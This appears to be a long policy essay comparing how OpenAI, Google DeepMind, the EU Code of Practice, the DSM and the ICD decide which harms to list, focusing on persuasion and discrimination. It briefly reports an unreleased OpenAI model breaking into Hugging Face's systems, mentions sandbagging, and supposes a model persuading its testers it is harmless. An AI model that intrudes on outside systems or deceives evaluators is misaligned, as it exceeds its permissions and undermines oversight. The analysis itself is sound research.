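Goldman and Kahn (2025) collected reactions to the downgrade of persuasion for Fortune in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that detects manipulated media, thought the downgrade was a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, a fellow at Brookings, said OpenAI had ignored context, since persuasion could be an existential danger for children or for people living under authoritarian governments. An anonymous AI safety researcher defended the decision, arguing that OpenAI could reasonably handle malicious persuasion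 through its terms of service, that the risk is hard to test before release, and that it is less clearly defined than help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Persuasion is also more mixed in its effects than those harms. Goldman and Kahn mention research in which conversations with a chatbot led people to question conspiracy theories, and a test of persuasive power alone would count that as a dangerous capability.

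The blogger thezvi gave the most detailed reply in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, finding that only one of the criteria could technically exclude persuasion, the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. The blogger agrees that a harm is less urgent if people can deal with it after it starts. But persuasion can keep people from dealing with the harm, because those whom a model has won over may not want to stop it, and a sufficiently persuasive model could convince its testers that it isn't persuasive.

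This is a good argument against relying on the criterion, but severity looks more likely to have been OpenAI's actual reason for excluding persuasion. The sentence that excludes it begins with the company's specific definition of severe harm. A capability that is merely hard to measure, or slow to do damage, can still become a Research Category if it could contribute to severe harm, as nuclear capabilities did. Leaving persuasion off both lists suggests that OpenAI doubted it could contribute to severe harm, or felt that other teams had the problem covered, which isn't one of the criteria. Such doubt would be a large change from the beta, where OpenAI had described critical persuasion as "a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states".

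The categories may change again. By August 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI had just issued its warning about Astra. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical levels. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promised to bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and deployment, but named no category that the company would add or remove.

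OpenAI doesn't seem to have published the new version of its framework by early December. *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, designated Astra as the first model at the critical level. It still linked to the April 2025 framework, which OpenAI had said it expected to update before any model reached that level. In November, *Managing frontier AI risk* arranged OpenAI's precautions by stage, from research to internal use to public release, and not by type of harm. The three Tracked Categories therefore remain in place, and persuasion is still outside them.

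### Three harms tested against the criteria

OpenAI has not published an assessment of each risk against each criterion, so the verdicts in this table are open to argument. They cover persuasion, emotional reliance and large-scale discrimination. Emotional reliance is a user's dependence on a chatbot for comfort or company to a damaging degree. Large-scale discrimination would result if many employers used the biased ranking model from the hiring example. OpenAI's paragraph on persuasion also mentions continuing work on emotional well-being and on preventing bias.

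| Criterion | Persuasion | Emotional reliance | Large-scale discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes, by indirect routes | Only if separate deaths add up | Doubtful |
| Measurable | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Severe | Depends on counting indirect effects | Only if separate deaths add up | Probably not |
| Net new | Yes, because of cost and scale | Mostly | No |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Disputed | No | No |

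Persuasion does not meet the severity criterion if an analyst counts only direct effects. A swung election kills nobody by itself, so the analyst has to add further steps, such as a war that the new government starts, to reach thousands of deaths. There is precedent for such steps, since radio propaganda helped to drive the Rwandan genocide in 1994. AI persuasion can still count as "net new", even though the Rwandan propaganda needed only a radio station, because OpenAI's wording takes account of cost and scale, and no propagandist in 2021 could afford a separate conversation with every voter. For an analyst who accepts indirect effects, the remaining question is whether the harm is irremediable.

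The last criterion would exclude emotional reliance even if it led to thousands of deaths. Adam Raine's parents allege that the damage to their son built up over months, which would mean the harm was not instantaneous. His death can't be undone, but a developer can change or withdraw a model before the next user dies, so further deaths aren't inevitable. Severity is harder to judge, because OpenAI's definition doesn't say whether the thousands must die in one event, although the company's Frontier Governance Framework does specify a single incident. Companion chatbots existed before 2021, though they were less capable and had fewer users. OpenAI has since added tests for emotional reliance, so measurement is not a lasting obstacle.

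Discrimination is the easiest of the three to measure, since an evaluator can compare the rankings of matched applications. It fails because it isn't new. Employers were turning down qualified women long before 2021, some of them with software. It would probably fail on severity too. Suppose employers use a model for ten million hiring decisions a year, and in one case out of a hundred an applicant loses a job that paid $5,000 more than the one she finds instead. Together the applicants lose $500 million a year, which is less than 1% of even $100 billion. An economist might estimate a smaller loss, because somebody else got each of those jobs. The definition counts deaths, injuries and money, but not unfair treatment itself.

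### Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold

*Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced Google DeepMind's new threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. The company's framework centres on "critical capability levels", at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without added safeguards. A model reaches the level for harmful manipulation if people could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts, and if this could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale.

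Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 2026) keeps its manipulation threshold in the same group as those for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. A separate group covers misalignment and the automation of AI research. The company calls the manipulation threshold exploratory and says it may change substantially.

Google DeepMind identifies the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm, rather than using a checklist like OpenAI's. It then defines the threshold as the minimum capabilities a model would need to follow those paths. This method can include harms that are slow or hard to measure, but it makes the choice harder to check, particularly as the company gives no figure for "severe". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of the research centre GovAI, suggests the company could justify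 its choice of thresholds better. Version 3.1 of the framework introduced lower thresholds for significant but not severe harm. These cover only weapons and misalignment, so there is still no threshold for manipulation that causes less than severe harm.

The two companies seem to agree on more of the facts than you would expect from their lists. Google DeepMind writes that harm from manipulation would develop relatively slowly and that society could defend itself, and OpenAI similarly points to societal solutions. Google DeepMind uses these facts to decide how strictly to protect the model from theft, and concludes that very costly security isn't warranted. OpenAI considers the speed of harm and the chance of a remedy when deciding which risks to list, so the same facts can keep a risk off its list.

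Google DeepMind has also tried to measure the risk. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) ran nine studies of the company's Gemini 3 Pro model with 10,101 participants from Britain, the United States and India. The studies covered public policy, finance and health. Participants first rated their belief about a question on a scale from 0 to 100. Some then chatted with the model for at least five exchanges, while a control group turned over information cards. The cards, like the model, favoured one side.

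The researchers gave the model a hidden goal in every chat. In one condition they told it to use specific manipulative tactics. In the other they specified no tactics and told it not to deceive the participant or invent misinformation. Afterwards the participants rated their belief again and chose whether to commit to an action in principle and whether to commit money. This let the researchers separately measure how often the model used manipulative tactics (its propensity) and how far people changed their beliefs or behaviour compared with the control group (its efficacy).

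The model changed both beliefs and behaviour, though results differed between countries and topics. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) reports that the model had the least success with health, where the test concerned preferences for dietary supplements. The model used manipulative tactics most when the researchers told it to, but how often it used them did not consistently predict whether it succeeded.

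These studies do not yet measure the threshold. Akbulut and colleagues count any change of mind after a chat, including one caused by a sound argument, so they call the result "persuasive" rather than "manipulative" efficacy. They also can't ethically cause serious harm to participants, so they measure small effects as an indicator of larger ones. King cautions that behaviour in the laboratory doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside it. Evidence that a model can change people's taste in supplements therefore doesn't show whether it could move a country towards violence.

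OpenAI's biological tests also rely on indirect evidence. They check whether a model can supply useful information at each of five stages of making and releasing a biological weapon, but not whether that information would lead to a successful attack. Still, each stage is a known step towards an attack, while the route from a changed opinion to mass harm is much less well understood.

### Should a harm have to be measurable?

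The case for requiring measurability is strongest where a company promises to hold back a model that crosses a line, because the company then needs a test that can show when a model has crossed it. The beta's high level for persuasion had no obvious test, since there is no standard "country-wide change agent" to compare a model with. When a threshold is that vague, people who want to release a model can usually argue that the model falls below it, so the promise doesn't bind them much. Testing also takes staff and computing power away from better-understood risks.

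A good measure rarely exists before someone has the job of creating it. If developers create categories only for harms they can already measure, a harm they leave out may never get the work needed to make it measurable. OpenAI's record partly supports this concern. In 2023 the company defined four levels of persuasion, and in 2024 it rated GPT-4o as medium, so it could measure the risk at least roughly. It listed harmful manipulation again in its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 because the EU's code of practice names it. In that framework, OpenAI describes its approach to assessing the risk as still in its early stages and sets no levels for it, though it sets three each for cyber offence, weapons and loss of control. By then Google DeepMind, which had set a threshold for the risk, had published its nine studies.

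Two companies are too few to prove much, and Google DeepMind's researchers had been studying manipulation before the threshold existed. OpenAI also has a practical reason to prefer monitoring its products after release. It updates models often and wants tests that can keep up, and a study with thousands of participants is slow. An automated count of manipulative tactics would be faster, but it can't replace human participants, because how often a model used these tactics didn't reliably predict whether they worked. Monitoring can uncover a network of fake accounts, but it reveals little about whether the messages changed readers' minds, and it begins only once the model is in use.

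Requiring a specific threat model also excludes harms that nobody has thought of. thezvi points out that the second version no longer mentions unknown unknowns. OpenAI still reviews its categories periodically, but it must now recognise a risk before adding it.

It is sensible to require that a harm be measurable before setting a threshold that can stop a release, but a taxonomy should also list harms that can't be measured. OpenAI makes this distinction in its Research Categories, which even include sandbagging, a capability that by its nature undermines measurement. Adding persuasion to those categories in 2025 would have been consistent, and leaving it out is harder to defend than the decision to stop tracking it.

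### Homosexuality and the definition of mental disorder

A similar dispute among American psychiatrists in the 1970s led them to write their first general test for what counts as a disorder. The DSM had classed homosexuality as a sexual deviation in its first edition, in 1952, and its second, in 1968. Many psychoanalysts blamed it on a disturbed childhood, but their evidence came mostly from patients who had sought treatment. In 1957 the psychologist Evelyn Hooker published a study of 30 gay and 30 straight men who were not in treatment. Experts who read the men's personality tests could not tell the two groups apart.

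Gay activists disrupted the American Psychiatric Association's annual meeting in 1970. At the 1972 meeting, John Fryer, a gay psychiatrist who feared for his career, spoke wearing a mask and using a microphone that distorted his voice. Robert Spitzer, a member of the association's committee on nomenclature, met protesters that autumn and arranged for them to present their case to the committee in early 1973.

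Spitzer then looked for what the disorders in the manual had in common. By his later account, nearly all of them regularly caused distress or went with a general impairment in social functioning. The exceptions were homosexuality and perhaps some of the other sexual deviations. He proposed distress or disability as the test of a mental disorder. Many gay people were content with their orientation and functioned well, so homosexuality did not count as a disorder under this test.

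The association's board voted to remove the diagnosis in December 1973, with no votes against. It substituted "sexual orientation disturbance", a diagnosis for people who were troubled by their homosexuality or wanted to change it. Opponents, among them the psychoanalyst Charles Socarides, forced a referendum. In 1974, 5,854 members (about 58%) voted to uphold the board's decision, 3,810 (about 38%) voted to overturn it, and the rest abstained. People have mocked the association ever since for settling a scientific question by ballot. But Hooker's evidence could show only that gay men were as well adjusted as straight men. The members still had to judge whether poor adjustment is what makes a condition a disorder.

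Spitzer's criterion was at least partly made to fit the case. He arrived at it while he was working on the case, by noticing that homosexuality was the exception. Psychiatrists also applied it unevenly. A man who was happy with a fetish and led an ordinary life would have counted as healthy under the same criterion, yet the manual did not require distress or impairment for a diagnosis of fetishism until 1994. This doesn't make the decision wrong, and the criterion also influenced later diagnoses. In 1980 the manual's third edition, which Spitzer led, built distress and disability into a general definition of mental disorder.

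The same check is possible for OpenAI. OpenAI writes in its change log that it set the criteria and updated the Tracked Categories "accordingly", but both appeared on the same day and outsiders can't verify the order. OpenAI's choices are somewhat uneven too. It tracks AI self-improvement, although it calls the consequences hard to predict and any deaths or losses would come only through what later systems did. It left out persuasion, which also does its damage through later steps. But OpenAI drew partly on Meta's criteria, so it did not invent the whole test to exclude persuasion.

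Removing the diagnosis of homosexuality benefited gay people, because the diagnosis had given employers and courts a medical reason to treat them badly. Many of the people who campaigned against it were gay. No one was harmed in this way by OpenAI's "persuasion" category. Its removal spared OpenAI some testing and one possible bar to releasing a model, which is a reason to expect more than a one-paragraph explanation from the company.

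Distress or disability also proved too broad as a general test. Someone whose husband has just died may be in great distress and unable to work without being ill. In 1992 Jerome Wakefield, a scholar of social work and psychiatry, proposed defining a disorder as a "harmful dysfunction", meaning that some mental mechanism fails to do what evolution selected it to do and the failure harms the person by the standards of their culture. Ordinary grief doesn't qualify, because the mechanism is working. Wakefield considered dysfunction a matter of fact and harm a value judgment, and he required both so that a society couldn't declare people disordered just because it disapproved of them.

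The psychologists Scott Lilienfeld and Lori Marino objected in 1995 that many mental capacities are by-products that evolution never selected for their present use. People have been reading for only a few thousand years, for example, so no mechanism can have evolved for it, yet clinicians treat a severe difficulty with reading as a disorder. A defender can answer that some older mechanism on which reading depends has failed, perhaps one for processing speech sounds. But such claims are hard to test, since nobody can observe the conditions in which the mechanism evolved. Homosexuality raises the same difficulty, because researchers disagree about its evolutionary origins. On Wakefield's definition, whether it counts as a disorder may then depend on whether it harms the person, and by which culture's standards. Much of the psychiatrists' argument in 1973 was about that question.

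## Who decides, and how the decision is contested

Different people can apply the same inclusion criteria and get different lists. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list of risks in a single paragraph, while members of the American Psychiatric Association voted in 1974 on whether to classify homosexuality as a mental disorder. The European Union appointed independent experts to write its list of severe AI risks, and let companies, campaigners and governments comment on each draft. Because the drafts are public, outsiders can see when the experts added or removed each risk and what people were asking for at the time.

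### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Under the Act, a risk is systemic if it is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The impact may come from the models' reach or from damage to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. High-impact capabilities are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

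Under the Act, a code of practice identifies the risks that meet this definition. Signing the Code is voluntary, and a developer can show compliance with the law in other ways. CSET describes the "presumption of conformity" that signatories receive as a strong incentive to sign. That may overstate the legal benefit, because under the final text, following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. But a company that does not sign has to work out for itself what will satisfy the regulator, the European Commission's AI Office.

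The AI Office chose 13 chairs and vice-chairs to write the Code. Oliver, Peukert and colleagues (2025) explain in *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that the office selected them for their expertise and independence, including having no financial interests, and for diversity of gender and geography. The chairs and vice-chairs led four working groups, three of which dealt with systemic risk. A first consultation brought in 427 submissions, a survey on the first draft 354, and a survey on the second draft 336. The chairs also held workshops for developers and met representatives of national governments and the European Parliament. Participants had no vote on the text. The chairs decided what to do with the comments, and the Commission could reject the result.

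### From six compulsory risks to four

The first draft, in November 2024, listed six risks for signatories to treat as systemic: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, automated AI research, persuasion and manipulation, and large-scale discrimination. Signatories could choose to identify others, such as large-scale invasions of privacy. The drafters had not yet settled the criteria for the list, and asked readers what should make a risk systemic. They also asked how to treat AI-generated images of child sexual abuse and sexual images of adults made without their consent.

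The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, complained that the list already favoured theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood over risks to fundamental rights for which there was evidence (CDT, 2024).

The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) sets out considerations for deciding which risks to include. Some come from the AI Act's definition. Others concern whether the harm comes quickly, sets off further harms, is hard to reverse, or allows a few people or events to have a large impact. The rest are practical: whether major international documents recognise the risk, whether a model's developer can assess it, and whether anyone has already shown how to assess some part of it.

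This draft had five compulsory risks, because the drafters had merged automated AI research into "loss of human oversight". Discrimination stayed on the list, with the widespread use of models in high-stakes automated decisions as one example, which would include the biased hiring model. Signatories also committed to "considering" a separate set of additional risks, among them privacy and abusive images.

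In March 2025, the third draft moved discrimination from the compulsory list to an appendix of risks for "potential consideration", alongside privacy, abusive images, the environment and many other subjects. The final text, published that July, kept the third draft's four compulsory risks but changed the rules for the rest.

| Risk | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
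| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Cyber offence | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Loss of control | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Automated AI research | Compulsory | Part of loss of oversight | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control |
| Manipulation | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
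| Discrimination | Compulsory | Compulsory | Optional | Must be considered |
| Abusive sexual images | Open question | Must be considered | Optional | Must be considered |
| Privacy | May be added | Must be considered | Optional | Must be considered |

Every draft listed manipulation, but the definition narrowed. The first version included misinformation, loss of trust in the media and the "oversimplification of knowledge". The final one covers the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. Because manipulation stayed on the list, OpenAI had to return to a subject it had dropped from its own Preparedness Framework.

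### Why discrimination lost its place

The drafters gave several reasons for the change, most of which can still be found in their critics' replies. *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a letter whose signatories include the Ada Lovelace Institute and the children's rights group 5Rights, quotes an explanatory note that accompanied the draft. According to the note, the drafters wanted to make compliance as easy as possible by adopting an approach that "many companies are already using".

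The letter's signatories replied that only one of the company frameworks cited in the note made a meaningful attempt to address human rights and child sexual abuse material. This objection is serious because companies write these frameworks to cover the catastrophes they have decided to track. OpenAI's criteria, for example, would exclude most discrimination. If regulators copy the frameworks because companies already use them, each company's omissions become part of the public standard.

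The drafters also argued that other laws deal better with these risks. Hiring is a good example for their side, because the AI Act classes recruitment software as high-risk and puts duties on its supplier. But the supplier may have built the software on another company's model. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) points out that the supplier must reduce only the risks it can reasonably address through the design of its own system or by providing technical information. If the bias comes from the underlying model, the supplier may be unable to remove it. The draft also didn't require the model's developer to tell the supplier how it had looked for bias. CDT found similar gaps in the EU's other digital laws. The Digital Services Act, for instance, requires risk assessments only from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users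 in the EU. The drafters' argument became weaker still in November 2025, when the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems.

The main legal dispute was about the word "specific". The drafters took it to mean that a risk is systemic only if it arises from capabilities at the frontier. Weaker models and simple tools such as spreadsheets can also discriminate, so discrimination doesn't obviously qualify. Eight of the politicians who had negotiated the Act, from the centre-right to the Greens, wrote to the Commission that March to reject this reading. They argued that the drafters had confused which models the law covers with which risks developers must assess. In their view, high-impact capabilities help to determine whether the law covers a model, but the developer of a covered model must assess every large-scale risk to health, safety, rights or society, whether or not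 the risk is new.

The politicians could cite one of the Act's recitals, which lists harmful bias and discrimination among possible systemic risks, while the drafters could cite the definition itself, which applies "specific" to the risk and not to the model. The definition is binding and the recital is not, so the drafters' reading seems more natural, even if the negotiators meant something else. CDT tried to satisfy that reading by citing research showing that larger language models can be more prejudiced against African American English even as they understand it better. This is evidence that one kind of discrimination can grow with capability, but it is less relevant to the hiring model, whose bias against women may have nothing to do with its size.

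Removing a risk from the compulsory categories had practical effects. CDT explains that developers had to define risk levels for each compulsory category, including one they would consider unacceptable, but could choose whether to do so for other risks. Outside assessors had to examine only the risks the developer had identified, so the Code did not require them to ask why a developer had left out discrimination.

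### The complaint about industry access

Critics also objected to how the drafters reached their decision. Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025), in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*, saw the change as a sign that the process was giving way to corporate interests. They reported that a participant at a workshop for civil society had spoken of the need to reduce demands on AI companies so that Europe wouldn't miss out on innovation. The workshop's rules prevented them from naming the participant. Two of the writers had taken part in the working groups, and the third had helped to write the Act as a parliamentary adviser. They overlap with the other critics, since Lazaro Cabrera works for CDT's European office, which signed the joint letter, as did Harris.

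The timing of the workshops gave the complaint some support. The European Commission's *Third draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* mentioned workshops for developers and member states, while those for civil society were still to come. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, alleged in April 2025 that model developers had privileged access to the chairs while most other participants had to submit questions through an app. Even *Next Steps in Addressing Systemic AI Risk* (Küsters, 2025), which was generally favourable about the second draft, mentioned procedural hurdles to more diverse participation.

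There is a reasonable case for meeting developers separately, because they know how their models are tested and the chairs needed to learn whether the Code's demands were feasible. But developers could also threaten not to sign the Code, an advantage over campaigners that equal access to meetings would not have removed. Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI code out finally*, a law firm's note on the third draft, reports that several large developers had said they would not sign the previous version. The Commission did not need campaigners' signatures, but a voluntary code is of little use to it if the largest developers refuse to sign.

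If the Code was late or inadequate, the Commission could impose common rules of its own instead, and the politicians' letter urged it to reject the Code if necessary. So while the companies could threaten to leave, the legislators could appeal to the Commission, which had the power to refuse the text. It isn't clear that discrimination lost its place because of the companies' threat, since the drafters also had a legal argument that they seem to have believed.

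Industry was also divided. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, still found parts of the draft too complex and beyond what the Act required. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act: Comments on the Third Code of Practice Draft* objected to the selected risks for a different reason. The company wanted regular updates so that developers could focus on more immediate concerns instead of trying to predict the technology years ahead.

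### Whether the final text kept two tiers

The final Code still ranks some risks above others, though accounts differ on this, and the lower tier is no longer optional in the same sense. Under Measure 2.1 of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, a developer first lists the risks its model could pose, based on five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It then analyses their nature and sources and decides which are systemic. Separately, it must include the four specified risks, regardless of the result of that analysis.

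Under Appendix 1, which Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces in full, developers compiling their list of risks "will draw upon" examples that include non-discrimination, privacy, public mental health, the environment, concentration of power and abusive sexual images. To count as systemic, a risk must have three essential characteristics: it is specific to high-impact capabilities, it has a significant impact on the EU market, and that impact can spread at scale. Developers may also weigh contributing characteristics, such as speed and irreversibility.

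A developer whose model employers use to rank job applicants has to consider discrimination, and the appendix names "discriminatory bias" as a possible source of systemic risk. But the developer could reason that the risk isn't specific to the most advanced models, because older hiring software also discriminated against women. It could then drop discrimination from its list, and it wouldn't have to write risk scenarios or decide how much discrimination would be unacceptable. OpenAI's "net new" criterion would have led to the same result. A developer can't make this argument about cyberattacks, even though people also hacked computers long before AI.

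The critics therefore won a duty to consider discrimination, but the test that had excluded it remained. The change came in the first revision after their letters, which suggests that the objections had some effect. However, the chairs don't seem to have changed their minds about the law. In a statement published with the final text, they asked the Commission to make clear that it would interpret the obligations as applying only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. If the Commission did so, a developer could exclude discrimination even more easily.

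The chairs also asked for regular reviews, perhaps every two years. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, another law firm's note, reports that the AI Office is to review the Code at least that often. No review had publicly changed the list by early December 2026, and official work that year was mostly about applying the existing text. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) describes a July meeting where the AI Office and the Code's signatories discussed how to implement particular measures. In October the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), which interprets the rules on who inside a company is responsible for managing risk.

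The AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests three weeks later. It can now ask developers for documents that show how they reached their conclusions. But Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* that developers still partly define compliance by their own criteria, and don't have to disclose choices such as what counts as safe or when to stop testing. She proposes a public taxonomy of those choices. Developers would still make their own decisions, but it would be harder for them to drop a risk unnoticed.

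Laura Lázaro Cabrera, one of the third draft's main critics, now co-chairs the AI Act Advisory Forum, which advises the Commission. The forum's members elected her in November 2026 to represent non-commercial views (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). A second co-chair, from an AI analytics company, represents commercial views. The forum can advise on the list but can't rewrite it.

### Financial ties on psychiatry's panels

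The EU excluded people with financial interests from writing its Code. The American Psychiatric Association has been less strict with the DSM, whose categories can affect the market for a drug. In 2006 the psychologist Lisa Cosgrove and colleagues found that 56% of the 170 people on the panels for the manual's fourth edition had at least one financial tie to a drug company. Every member of the panels on mood disorders and schizophrenia had such a tie.

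For the fifth edition, published in 2013, the association required panel members to disclose their ties to industry. It also barred them from taking more than $10,000 a year from industry or holding more than $50,000 in company shares, but it exempted unrestricted research grants. Even so, Cosgrove and Sheldon Krimsky reported in 2012 that 69% of the task force had ties to industry, up from 57% for the previous edition. Among the panels, the figure was 67% for mood disorders, 83% for psychotic disorders and 100% for sleep disorders.

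In a later study, Davis, Cosgrove and colleagues looked up contributors to the DSM-5-TR, the 2022 revision of the text, in a federal database of payments to doctors instead of relying on what panel members chose to disclose. They could check only the 92 contributors who were physicians based in the United States. Of these, 55 (60%) had received payments between 2016 and 2019, totaling about $14.2 million. The 60% includes people who had accepted only a meal as well as people with consulting contracts, so on its own it is a poor measure of how dependent the panels were on industry.

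None of these studies can show that money changed a diagnosis. The most disputed case is grief. The fourth edition advised against diagnosing major depression in the first two months after a bereavement unless the symptoms were especially severe. The fifth edition removed this exception, so more people could receive the diagnosis and antidepressants. Critics blamed the panel's ties to drug companies. Defenders replied that depression after a death resembles depression after a divorce or the loss of a job, for which the manual had never made an exception. A psychiatrist with no ties to drug companies could find that argument convincing. The psychotic disorders panel proposed a new diagnosis for young people with mild psychotic symptoms, which might have created another market for drugs, but the association put it in an appendix for further study.

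Companies that draw up their own AI harm taxonomies have a more direct conflict of interest, because the people who decide on a category work for the firm that would have to pay for the tests. A rule against outside income would not remove that conflict. The EU's rule removed one kind of bias from its panel, but experts who are independent of companies can still share a professional outlook. Those who study catastrophic misuse will probably find it easier to imagine a cyberattack than a thousand unfair job rejections, and CDT's complaint about the first draft was partly about that.

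### "Old age" in the ICD

Anyone who registers on the World Health Organization's website can propose a change to the ICD, with a rationale and supporting evidence, and other users can comment. WHO staff screen the proposal and send it to expert groups. One committee advises on the medical science and another on how the change would affect the classification and statistics. WHO then decides. It can therefore reject a proposal with a sound medical argument because the change would make new data hard to compare with older data.

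The dispute over "old age" began when WHO, while revising ICD-10, gave that title to the code for "senility". Coders used the code when a certificate gave no more specific cause. WHO explained that it changed the title because "senility" had acquired negative connotations. The World Health Assembly adopted ICD-11 with the new title in 2019, and few people outside the field noticed for two years.

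In 2021 geriatricians and organisations for older people began a campaign against listing "old age" in the ICD. Its leaders included Alexandre Kalache, a former director of WHO's programme on ageing. The campaigners feared that doctors would stop looking for treatable illness in older patients, that "old age" on death certificates would hide the real causes, and that the label would make age itself seem a disease. Some researchers on ageing hoped instead that a place in the ICD would help them win funding and regulatory approval for drugs that slow ageing.

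WHO withdrew the title "old age" shortly before ICD-11 came into effect in January 2022 and replaced it with "ageing associated decline in intrinsic capacity", but kept the code, MG2A. There were good statistical reasons to keep it, because doctors do certify deaths as due to old age. In Japan, "senility" accounts for more than one death in ten, and Queen Elizabeth II's death certificate, in September 2022, gave "old age" as the only cause. If WHO had deleted the code, statisticians would have had to put such deaths in another category, probably one for unknown causes.

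The campaigners achieved a great deal in a few months, but they changed the category's title more than the classification. A death with no more specific cause still goes into the same category. One of the campaigners' aims was to discourage doctors from writing off older patients, and the new title may help with that, but it can't make doctors look for a more specific cause.

WHO's critics also made a request that was easier to grant than the one from the EU's critics. WHO could drop two words with almost no effect on the people who use its statistics. Restoring discrimination to the compulsory list would have given every signatory another risk to test, and some might have refused to sign.

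### Lists changed by government instruction

Governments can change a list of harms without having to show that the harms themselves have changed. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework. The administration said it wanted to protect free speech and keep ideological aims out of AI systems. The plan offered no evidence that misinformation had become less harmful.

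The effect depends on which documents NIST revises. The framework, published in 2023, is mainly a method for managing risk and names few harms, though it includes guidance for organisations to prioritise diversity and inclusion in the teams that manage AI risk. A 2024 companion document on generative AI lists 12 risks, including "information integrity" (which includes misinformation), environmental impact and harmful bias. Deleting information integrity and environmental impact would follow fairly directly from the instruction, while harmful bias might stay under a different description. As of early 2026, NIST had not replaced the 2023 version of the framework. But an agency that knows which words its government dislikes may avoid them in new documents well before it revises existing ones.

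In February 2025, Britain changed the remit of its AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, and renamed it the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, and the government said it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The institute also gained a team on criminal misuse, whose work includes fraud and child sexual abuse images. Britain therefore dropped discrimination as a focus a few weeks before the EU did, and it published no draft for comment.

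The narrower remit still allows some research on politics. In December 2025, researchers from the institute and several universities published a study in *Science* of how chatbots change political opinions, with nearly 77,000 participants in Britain. The government could have dropped persuasion in the same announcement that dropped bias, but chose to keep it. The EU's Code also kept manipulation and dropped discrimination, although the two governments reached that result in very different ways.

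### What changes the list and what changes its reception

The people who could approve or overrule a text had the clearest effect on what it contained. A minister took bias out of the British institute's remit with one announcement. The EU received more than a thousand submissions, but making one gave nobody the right to keep discrimination on the list. Consultation can still matter when it produces an argument the drafters hadn't considered, or when it reaches somebody who can reject the draft. The politicians' letter reached somebody with that power, which may be why the final text moved some way towards their position.

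The rule for adding a risk to the list matters nearly as much. As long as a risk has to be "specific" to frontier capabilities, new chairs could hold many more workshops and still leave discrimination out. The Commission would probably do more to bring it back by stating clearly that reach alone can make a risk systemic. Companies' freedom to refuse to sign also affects the list, because it gives drafters a reason to leave out whatever might drive signatories away.

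Disclosure rules, consultation figures and advisory forums seem to have had less effect on the categories. They mostly give people reasons to trust a list or to attack it. The DSM's disclosure rules, for example, gave Cosgrove and Krimsky material for their criticism, but most of the task force still had ties to industry. The EU took the stronger measure of excluding people with such ties, though nobody can say what its list would have looked like otherwise.

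Acceptance still matters, particularly for a list that people are free to ignore. The EU's drafters cut the compulsory risks to four and published a Code that most of the leading American developers signed. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the risk list.

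## Drawing boundaries between categories and testing whether people agree on them

Once a harm is on a list, someone has to decide which cases belong to it. Suppose a chatbot tells a user that an immigrant family down the road deserves a beating. A labeller, the person or model that assigns categories, could file this under either hate or violent crime, so the two categories overlap. If the chatbot had said only that it understood the neighbours' anger, the labeller would have to decide whether the answer was bad enough to meet the threshold for inclusion at all. The makers of the list also had to decide how finely to divide the categories, such as whether to have one for all hostile speech or separate ones for insults, threats and incitement.

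### Overlap

Vidgen and colleagues "sought to make the categories mutually exclusive" in version 0.5 of the MLCommons taxonomy. By version 1.0, Ghosh and colleagues conceded that a response endorsing violent crime against a particular race could belong under both hate and violent crimes.

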